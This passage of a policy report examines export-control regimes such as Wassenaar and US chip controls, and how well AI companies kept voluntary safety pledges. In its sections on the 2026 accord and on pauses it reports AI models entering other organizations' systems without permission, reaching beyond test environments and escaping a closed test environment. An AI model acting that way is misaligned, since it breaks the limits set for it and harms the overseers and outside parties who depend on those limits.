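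The American proposal was also stricter than the agreed text required. It would have required licences for exports to every country except Canada, and officials would normally have refused them for products that supported attacks on previously unknown flaws. The Commerce Department received more than 260 comments, mostly critical, and decided to rewrite the rule. In early 2016 the government said it would ask the other members to renegotiate the control itself.

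The countries that had already acted also applied the rules differently. Italy gave Hacking Team, a spyware company, a single licence covering many destinations, then revoked it in 2016 after leaked files revealed some of its customers. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan in 2015 because it found the local rules too complicated to follow safely.

The members made little progress on the American request in 2016. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt technology that people share to report a flaw or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the control on software by replacing the broad terms "operation" and "communication" with "command and control". The United States published its rule in October 2021, with an exception for most ordinary security work. The rule took effect on March 7, 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement and more than seven years after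 the EU acted.

The Americans had found a real defect that the governments adopting the text quickly had missed, and the exemptions they negotiated helped researchers in every member country, so not all of the delay was free-riding. The early adopters also showed what the control did in practice. But correcting the defect required another consensus, which left the countries that had acted promptly with the worse text for four years. The defect also doesn't explain why the United States took more than four further years to adopt the better wording agreed in 2017.

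The same thing could easily happen with AI safety rules. A definition of a dangerous capability might also cover the work of researchers who test for it, and if the agreement could be corrected only by consensus, one member could block the correction for as long as it wanted. If the text let members exempt safety research provisionally and review the exemption later, they could fix the problem without waiting for everyone to agree.

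### Russia's veto

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put two members of the Wassenaar Arrangement at war. According to SIPRI, the invasion severely affected three of the export control regimes, including Wassenaar. By then, Western governments were using export controls against Russia while needing its consent to update the control lists they shared with it.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Russia has sometimes obstructed changes to the lists and treated information exchanges as a chance to gather intelligence. The European Commission (2025) also blamed Russia's behavior for the difficulty of reaching decisions. New controls on chipmaking or quantum technology would have made it harder for Russia to import what its own industry could not make, so it had an obvious reason to object. The basic document has no procedure for expelling a member,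 and because all decisions require consensus, Russia could presumably have blocked an attempt to add one.

The obstruction never stopped all work. The plenary chair's statements suggest that it was worst early on, although the pandemic had also interrupted the work. Members held their first plenary since 2019 in late 2022, and in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) the chair said only that work on the lists had "progressed". Members had updated the lists by the time of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). In December 2025 they revised entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer mattered militarily. The chair's statement names no chip or quantum technology among the changes. Members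 can still agree on routine updates, but much less easily on the technologies over which they are competing. They are due to meet again in December 2026.

An AI agreement that included every leading country and worked by consensus would have the same weakness, and its limits would go out of date sooner. A computing threshold for AI models written in 2019 would be almost meaningless now, while a parachute control from that year is still useful. A member could undermine the agreement just by refusing updates until the old limits became irrelevant.

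### Matching controls outside the Arrangement

Governments that wanted to control new technologies began adopting export controls separately, using the same technical limits. In 2023 and 2024, Spain, Britain, France, Canada and other countries put national controls on quantum computers, with thresholds starting at 34 quantum bits. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes these controls as an early step toward a new regime. The "minus one" in the title refers to the possible exclusion of Russia.

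The United States joined them on September 6, 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) introduced controls on quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment, equipment for 3D-printing metal, and technology for a new kind of transistor. The bureau acknowledged that the relevant regime had not adopted these controls and said it would keep trying to have them added to the common list.

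The rule also created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. Exporting the new items requires an American licence, whatever the destination, unless the receiving country has equivalent controls on the same item. What an exporter faces depends on the destination:

| Destination | American policy on the new items |
|---|---|
| A country with equivalent controls | No licence needed |
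| A close partner without them | Licence needed, normally approved |
| China, Russia and other countries of concern | Licence needed, normally refused |
| Most other countries | Licence needed, decided case by case |

The exception works item by item, as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban worked chemical by chemical. A country that controls quantum computers but not the new transistor technology gets easier trade only in quantum computers. Under the exception, however, the United States alone decides whose controls are equivalent, and it can add a country as soon as that country acts. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Updates Eligiblity Table for New Advanced Tech License Exception* (2024) reports that the bureau added Denmark, Finland and Japan for the appropriate items on September 17, eleven days after the rule took effect.

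The exception is a fairly weak incentive for close partners, who would usually receive a licence anyway and so save only time and paperwork. Many had already decided to adopt the controls. The bureau attributes this to long discussions between the governments, so the exception probably rewarded coordination more than it caused it. Russia and China also get nothing from the exception, and neither has a vote.

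Separate national controls created a new problem inside the EU, where goods move freely but each government licenses its own exports. A company could need a licence to export a quantum computer from one member state but not from another. The European Commission had proposed a common solution in January 2024. By May 23, 2025, every EU government had accepted the additional commitments, which allowed the Commission to add them to the EU list that applies in all 27 member states, including Cyprus. The new entries took effect in November 2025, more than a year after the American rule.

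Governments now use both methods. The EU update of September 2026 combined the formal regimes' decisions with further commitments by member states. It included equipment for developing and inspecting the masks used in advanced chipmaking, machines that clean single wafers, and some advanced computing chips. Britain's changes planned for December 2026 also combine the regimes' decisions with chip-equipment controls that it attributes to wider international commitments. Governments can therefore adopt controls despite a veto, but controls adopted this way lack some features of the Arrangement, including a single published list and a duty to tell other members about refused sales.

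### The United States moves first on chips

On October 7, 2022, the United States acted before its allies and restricted exports to China of the chips used to train AI models and the equipment for making advanced chips. It did not wait for agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia would have had a vote.

The United States could restrict advanced AI chips largely by itself because American companies, above all Nvidia, designed the best ones, and American law also applies to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Nvidia responded to the first limits by designing slightly weaker versions for China that fell just below them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap a year after the first limits.

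Equipment was harder, because Japanese and Dutch companies could sell machines that American companies no longer could. The most important was ASML, the Dutch manufacturer that dominates lithography, the process of printing circuit patterns on silicon. The allies needed months to follow:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | The American rules begin |
| January 2023 | The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reach an understanding, which they do not publish |
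| July 23, 2023 | Japan requires licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| September 1, 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for ASML's more advanced immersion machines |
| January 1, 2024 | ASML's permission to complete most existing Chinese orders for these machines ends |
| September 7, 2024 | The Netherlands extends its licence requirement to two older models |

The gap was more than nine months for Japan. It was formally nearly eleven months for the Netherlands, but almost fifteen for machines that Chinese customers had already ordered.

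### What Chinese buyers imported in the gap

China imported about $40 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2023, 14% more than in 2022, although its total imports fell by about 5%. ASML's annual sales to China rose from €2.9 billion to €7.3 billion. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 24% in the second and 46% in the third, then fell to 39% in the fourth. This closely resembles stockpiling before a deadline, and some of it surely was, because buyers could have anticipated the Dutch rules since January.

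There are other explanations, though. ASML said it had delivered less than half of what Chinese customers ordered over the previous two years, because it could not build machines fast enough. When chipmakers elsewhere postponed their orders in 2023, ASML used the spare capacity to fill older orders from China. China was also building many factories for ordinary chips, such as those in cars and appliances, and most of the machines for these factories needed no licence.

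Sales after the gap closed support this account. In each of the first two quarters of 2024, when the Dutch restrictions on the more advanced machines were fully in force, China accounted for 49% of ASML's machine sales, though of a smaller total. American companies also sold more to China, even though US rules had applied since October 2022. Lam Research had expected those rules to cost it at least $2 billion of revenue in 2023, but it earned 48% of its revenue in China in the quarter that ended in September 2023. Applied Materials, another large American supplier, earned 45% of its revenue there in the quarter that ended in January 2024, up from 17% a year earlier.

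Sales rose for American companies as well as for Japanese and Dutch ones. If the allies' delay had been the main cause of the increase, sales should have moved from the American companies to the others. Much of the increase therefore reflects demand for equipment that none of the three governments restricted, although buyers may also have been stockpiling it in case the rules became stricter.

The delay could still have done harm, because even relatively few advanced machines matter. A lithography machine can print chips for decades, so machines delivered before a country bans their export keep working unless the suppliers also refuse to repair them. The same would be true of chips that a country bought before an AI agreement took effect, so negotiators should not expect a late joiner's compliance to undo what happened before it joined.

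### Why the last supplier is the hardest to hold

Suppose three countries each have one company that makes a certain machine. Sales to a rival bring a total profit of 9 a year, or 3 for each country. Each country would gain some security if the rival could not get the machine at all, but none if even one supplier kept selling.

If one country stops selling, it loses 3, and the other two take its customers and earn 4.5 each. If a second stops, the third earns the full 9. So each country that stops selling increases what the remaining sellers can earn. The last country will stop only if it values the added security at more than 9, three times what it earned at the start. The agreement holds only if all three countries value the security that highly, or if the others can penalise the one that sells. A penalty of 5, for example, would lower the required value from 9 to 4.

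A sole supplier also gives up 9, but nobody can undercut it and only one government has to be persuaded. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. The machines are on the Wassenaar list, so exporting them requires a licence. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has withheld a licence for China since 2019, and China has not received any machines. That control has held while the wider Arrangement struggled, and it did not depend on the other 41 members.

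The United States has also threatened suppliers with something like a penalty. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) extended American export controls to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment and added controls on the high-speed memory that AI chips need. It exempted equipment from countries such as Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. A government can thus keep the United States from regulating its companies by regulating them itself.

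Companies can create leakage too. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), Applied Materials moved some assembly and testing to South Korea to avoid losing business after the United States restricted one of its customers. Its compliance staff wrongly concluded that the machines then counted as foreign. In February 2026, the company agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum of twice the value of the sales.

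The coalition of equipment suppliers still has gaps. In July 2026, Chen and Tozzi argued in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that the United States must rally its partners to keep militarily important equipment from China.

### The leader relaxes its own rules

The United States, which leads the coalition, has both tightened and loosened its own controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and announced in May that it would rescind it. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits, and in July it let sales resume. In September 2025 it extended its controls to companies at least half owned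 by those on its restricted lists. Less than two months later, during trade talks with China, it suspended that extension for a year.

The largest relaxation was for the H200, a considerably more powerful Nvidia chip. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China and take 25% of the revenue, according to Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. Critics argued that the revenue share amounted to charging for an export licence, which American law forbids. In January 2026 the bureau replaced its general policy of refusal with case-by-case review for some chips already on sale in the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) calls this a significant change from the policy in place since 2022.

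Records released by a congressional committee show that the bureau licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports. The committee highlighted four Chinese companies, all on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have military backing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said bureau head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

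Few of these chips seem to have arrived. The records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped". In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China itself was restricting the imports. It admitted the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, only in August and under its own case-by-case licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company is thought to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. By November 18 Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China despite having US approval, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

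We can therefore learn little from the relaxation about what would happen if China could buy as many American chips as it wanted. It also did not lead the allies to abandon their own controls, since the EU and Britain were still adding chip equipment to theirs in the second half of 2026. Supporters of the sales can argue that selling China chips gives it less reason to develop its own, while selling it equipment helps it do so. But a Dutch minister will find it harder to explain ASML's lost sales when the American government is taking a quarter of the proceeds from Nvidia's.

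On November 19, 2026, the United States tightened its rules again. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been able to rent them in data centers abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to export advanced chips to data centers anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Data centers already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that they will be diverted. American companies operating there are exempt if they report on their activities.

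The Commerce Department also warned countries that tolerate evasion that it may restrict imports from them, require new licences for chips or lower their standing in the American export system. Wassenaar has no penalty this strong, but the countries facing it had no part in writing the rule, and after the reversals of 2025 they may wonder how long it will last.

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands never published their January 2023 understanding, so outsiders cannot tell whether it limited American chip sales. If it did not, the United States was free to relax its restrictions while its partners kept theirs. Countries that follow a leader into an AI safety agreement could protect themselves by insisting on a published text that sets out the leader's obligations as well as their own.

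## Which voluntary safety commitments have AI companies kept?

AI companies' main safety pledges are public, unlike the 2023 understanding on chipmaking equipment, so anyone can compare what a company promised with what it has since disclosed. Companies made the largest sets of pledges at governments' request: to the White House in 2023, around a summit in Seoul in 2024, through an EU code of practice in 2025 (the only set backed by a law), and to the White House again in September 2026.

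### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI made them in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, which is called red-teaming
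- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
- help people identify audio and images made with AI
- publish reports on what their models can do and how safe they are
- study the risks of AI to society
- use AI to work on society's greatest challenges

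The commitments had no deadlines. The companies said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody created a mechanism to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done. A company that broke a commitment faced bad publicity if the breach was discovered.

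The terms also changed as the group grew. In July 2023 the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company with no plans to build a model that powerful could have signed without having to do anything. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the best one the signatory had produced.

### Who kept them

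Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 smaller ones, using the original wording, and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each one by the end of 2024. A company scored one point for each commitment that its own published documents showed it had met, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and commitment. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

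The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple just 13%. The companies did best where a promise was cheap or good for business:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses for which models are unsuitable | 15 |
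| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Red-team for every kind of risk listed | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Developers want customers to know what their models can do, so they would probably have published that information without a pledge. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum by belonging to the same government-run consortium. Wang and colleagues found much less evidence that companies used such forums to tell each other about dangers.

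The commitment to identify AI-made audio and images had the highest average score of the eight commitments, at 92%. That figure is inflated because half the companies made no such models and received points for a commitment that did not apply to them. The eight companies that did make them still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment. Many of them follow a shared industry standard for labelling content, which probably made compliance easier.

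The worst-kept commitment was protecting model weights. Eleven companies scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 67%. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% can be right, because with eleven zeros and a top score of 67% the average could not exceed 21%. The second-lowest average was 34%, for offering rewards for reporting vulnerabilities. That low score is more surprising, since a company that offers rewards needs outsiders to know about them.

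Wang and colleagues also found that early signatories scored higher, with the July 2023 group averaging 69% and the September group 45%. Six of the seven early signatories were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, and without it the early group's average rises to 74%. The gap therefore seems to reflect being a large frontier developer, with safety staff and a habit of publishing, rather than signing early or being more committed. Several of the later companies mostly use or support other developers' models and produce few model weights of their own, so a promise to guard weights means little in their case.

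### What public evidence cannot show

A company can score zero without having broken its promise. The companies promised to publish evidence of what they did only in the commitment on public reporting, and a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would get the same score as one with no security.

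The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their commitments. The researchers used only what companies published about themselves, and gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

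The study's main limitation is that it doesn't show whether the pledges changed what companies did. A company that had been red-teaming its models since 2022 scored the same point as one that started because of its pledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, saying what they did about each part of it and what they would have done anyway. Companies may not be able to answer the last part honestly, but outsiders would at least have a set date on which to ask about the commitment.

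Governments can see more than the public, but this helps outsiders only if they disclose it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy advocates asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which federal officials review frontier models. Because the process was confidential, outsiders could not judge what the companies had agreed to or whether they were doing it.

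### A deadline in Paris

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, were narrower and had a deadline. The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. The signatories came from North America, Europe, the Middle East, South Korea and China, a much broader coalition than the one in Washington.

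Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. As written, this is one of the strongest promises AI companies have made. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had reached them, and the commitments included no penalty for missing the deadline or ignoring the framework.

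METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline:

| | Framework in METR's count | No framework in METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Original signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft) | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
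| Later signatories | Magic, Nvidia | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before the Seoul summit or had announced them just before it, so those did not result from the pledge. But Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit or as it opened, probably because of the pledge's deadline. Governments similarly rushed to ratify the Montreal Protocol in December 1988.

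xAI met the deadline only in form. It published a draft in February and promised a revised version within three months. That date passed in May with no new version, and the company published one in August. No government or fellow signatory imposed any penalty for the delay, or on the companies that had published nothing.

The 12 companies' frameworks also scored low when SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded them in 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework combining the best parts of all 12 would have scored only 52%. These criteria are arguably stricter than anything the companies agreed to in Seoul, but a promise to write a framework leaves a company much freedom over what goes in it.

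The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers companies' conduct more broadly. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, but outside experts do the grading. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Zhipu (by then called Z.ai) and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that might threaten human survival. The grades reflect what the experts think companies should do rather than what the companies promised, so a low grade is not evidence of a breach. Still, the index's ranking resembles that of Wang and colleagues, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of Meta in both.

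### Did Google break its promise?

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public and called the release experimental. It had not yet published a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google published a six-page card on April 16, 22 days later, and researchers complained that it gave too little detail about the safety tests. Google published a fuller version later that month.

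In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, organized the letter. The signatories objected to the delay and to how little Google had said about the role of outside testers.

A head of product for Gemini had already said in April that Google used experimental releases to gather feedback before a full launch, would publish a model card when the model became generally available, and had already tested it for safety. In reply to the letter, Google said that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the British government's AI Security Institute.

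The wording of the Seoul commitments supports Google's position more than its critics'. Companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model, and Google said it had done so. They also promised to be open about how they were implementing the commitments and to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all", but set no deadline for doing so. The 2023 White House commitments, which Google had also signed, come closer to settling the matter because they call for a report on every significant new public release. However, they also set no deadline and do not specify whether an experimental release counts.

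However, the parliamentarians were right about the purpose of the promise. People can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one, and a safety report is most useful before people start using the model. For a developer that produces a new generation every six months, twenty-two days is also about an eighth of the time between generations. If a company can postpone its report by calling a release experimental, the promise does not restrain it much.

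The dispute ended with each side maintaining that it was right, because nobody had the authority to rule on the complaint. The British government had co-hosted the Seoul summit but had no power to decide whether a signatory was in breach, and the signatories had no procedure for examining one another.

### The code with a law behind it

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most powerful models. Companies choose whether to sign, but the EU's AI Act already places duties on them in all three areas, and the code describes one way to carry out those duties.

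About two dozen companies had signed the code by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticized the rest as harmful to innovation.

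A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission then focuses on whether the company follows the code, and may take its commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that refuses has to show compliance another way and can expect more requests for information. Meta therefore still has to assess and reduce the risks of any model powerful enough to fall under the safety rules, and xAI has to find its own way to comply with the law on copyright and transparency. Signing does not give a company immunity, because it can follow the code and still break the Act.

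A company that refuses the code still has the same obligations but loses a convenient way of meeting them, whereas a company that never signed the Seoul commitments is not obliged to produce a safety framework.

The code is also much more precise. Signatories to the safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model's risks, with the report normally due by the time the model goes on the European market. They must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The deadline for a first report on a serious incident ranges from two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Under these terms, Google's dispute would have been mainly about whether an experimental release counts as putting a model on the market, which a regulator could have decided.

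The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer described at the start, a three-month delay costs $2 billion and saves it only $1 billion of harm, so waiting leaves it $1 billion worse off. If the law required the delay and the developer had annual revenue of $100 billion, it would risk a fine of up to $3 billion for not waiting. It would then do better to wait if it saw more than a one-in-three chance of paying the full amount. Fines of this size can therefore change a company's decision if the regulator is likely to catch a violation and willing to charge close to the maximum.

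It is still unclear whether the Commission will do so, because its power to enforce these duties began only in August 2026. Outsiders may also find the code harder to study than the earlier pledges, because the most detailed documents go to the AI Office and companies publish summaries at most. Researchers who repeated Wang and colleagues' exercise on the code might give a low score to a company that had sent the AI Office everything it asked for.

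### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, executives of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta) joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that a company training and deploying frontier models should establish:

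| Layer | Who is responsible | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | The teams that run them | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment |
| Internal checks | A separate team inside the company | Confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal |
| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls are working |
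| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receive reports from all the others and make sure that the company fixes what they find |

The controls have to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways. Three of the six signatories had recently disclosed hacking or unintended access by models. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without permission during tests, and OpenAI and Meta reported that models had reached beyond their test environments.

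Mascellino reports no deadline for putting the layers in place and no penalty for failing to. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it says governments may eventually want to make the measures law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg defended the accord as "a start" that the whole industry could accept, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

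The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in some ways. It has fewer signatories, most of which build frontier models, so its terms mostly make sense for the companies that signed it. It also assigns particular people inside each company to find problems and particular directors to get them fixed, so a safety team that finds a dangerous flaw a week before a launch can take it to those directors.

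But the independent auditor may not add much at first. Companies arrange their financial controls in a similar way, with internal checks, an outside auditor and a board committee. The law requires those financial audits, and auditors apply accounting standards that a company cannot write for itself. AI safety has no equivalent standards yet. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop some, so the companies will help write the rules for their own audits.

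It is hard to judge what the six companies have done since September. The auditors' reports go to directors, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish them. The public might not be able to tell whether a company has all four layers working by December 2026 or none. Some of the signatories already had safety teams and outside evaluators before September, so even a full set of controls would not show that the accord had produced them. The 2023 commitments had the same weakness, which Wang and colleagues had publicly warned about more than a year before September 2026.

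### What goes with compliance?

| Pledge | Precision | Deadline | Outside checking | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Low | None | None | Bad publicity |
| Seoul, 2024 | High for publishing a framework, low for its contents | February 2025 | None | Bad publicity |
| EU code, 2025 | High | By a model's launch; 2 to 15 days for incidents | The EU's AI Office and independent evaluators | Fines under the AI Act |
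| White House, 2026 | Moderate | None reported | An auditor who reports to the company's board | Bad publicity |

American law also forbids companies to deceive consumers, so a regulator could in principle act against a company that falsely claimed to be keeping a pledge. It would be harder to prove the claim false if the pledge were vague.

The best evidence that companies keep voluntary commitments concerns deadlines. Five large companies published frameworks within days of the Paris summit, which was the deadline, although the only penalty for missing it was embarrassment. The deadline worked because anyone could check whether a company had published a framework by the day of the summit. Companies under pressure tend to do the visible part of a promise first, and the deadline did not improve the quality of the frameworks, which was harder to check.

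Precision helps for a similar reason, though its effect is hard to separate from how burdensome a commitment is. "Report what models can do" is clear, and all 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study did it, but such reports also advertise the models. An insider-threat program is about as easy to define, but only one company showed that it had one. Sharing information with the government may be a better example of precision helping. The two companies credited with doing so, OpenAI and Anthropic, had each signed a separate agreement giving a named government institute access to their models. Once a particular official was expecting access, the company could not easily claim that joining a consortium counted as sharing information.

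The evidence on penalties is weaker, because companies choose which pledges to sign. Meta signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the 2026 accord, but refused to sign the code, the only pledge backed by law. Barrett's theory predicts this pattern, since an agreement that requires little can attract nearly everyone. If the code's signatories turn out to have an excellent record, part of the reason will be that the companies least willing to comply never signed.

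A fairer test would compare how one company responds to two pledges that ask for the same thing. Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but METR's count in March did not include one from Mistral. In July, Mistral agreed to sign the EU's code, which requires a framework for any model powerful enough to fall under its safety chapter. If Mistral now produces one for the AI Office, the reason will probably be the threat of a fine rather than the promise it made in Seoul.

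## What happens when the leading developer restrains itself first?

Companies made most of their safety pledges together, but a leading developer can also restrain itself first and hope that its rivals follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that they often will, and calls this a "race to the top". The opposing view is that a leader that slows down hands its lead to a less careful developer. Anthropic has also used this argument to explain why it no longer promises to pause alone.

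In Amodei's account, the race to the top works largely through hiring. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some candidates choose the company over its competitors for that reason. Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

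Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the tradeoff is not worthwhile if Anthropic's own standards are too low, because its rivals would then race it towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards better practices. Amodei also accepts that a company can set an example from second place, which weakens the case for leading.

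The argument against going first depends on what rivals do while the leader holds back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the rival always races, the leader's restraint lowers the risk only until the rival catches up.

### Has a leader's example spread?

A company that adopts a practice after Anthropic has not necessarily copied it, since both may have reacted to the same accident or to pressure from the same government. If hiring spreads good practices, the companies that lost the most candidates for lacking a practice should adopt it first, and they could check this in their own recruitment records. If rivals copy only the practices that barely slow them down and use the leader's delays to catch up, the sceptics are closer to the truth.

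Safety frameworks are probably Anthropic's best example of other developers following its lead. It published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, so at least some would probably have written something anyway.

Embedded evaluators spread much faster, at least as a promise. Anthropic committed to them in an essay on September 12, 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the essay came out at 10 a.m. At 12:30 p.m., OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the commitment "a great idea" and added that "we will do the same", in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). OpenAI was directly copying Anthropic's promise, but evaluators don't require a company to slow down,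 and Altman replied while members of Congress were demanding action on AI.

Pauses are a harder test of whether one developer's restraint leads others to follow. Anthropic paused some training around the start of September after hacks by rogue AI agents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a closed test environment. A company statement said this came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Both companies had recent incidents to worry about, so the pauses don't show that one company was following the other.

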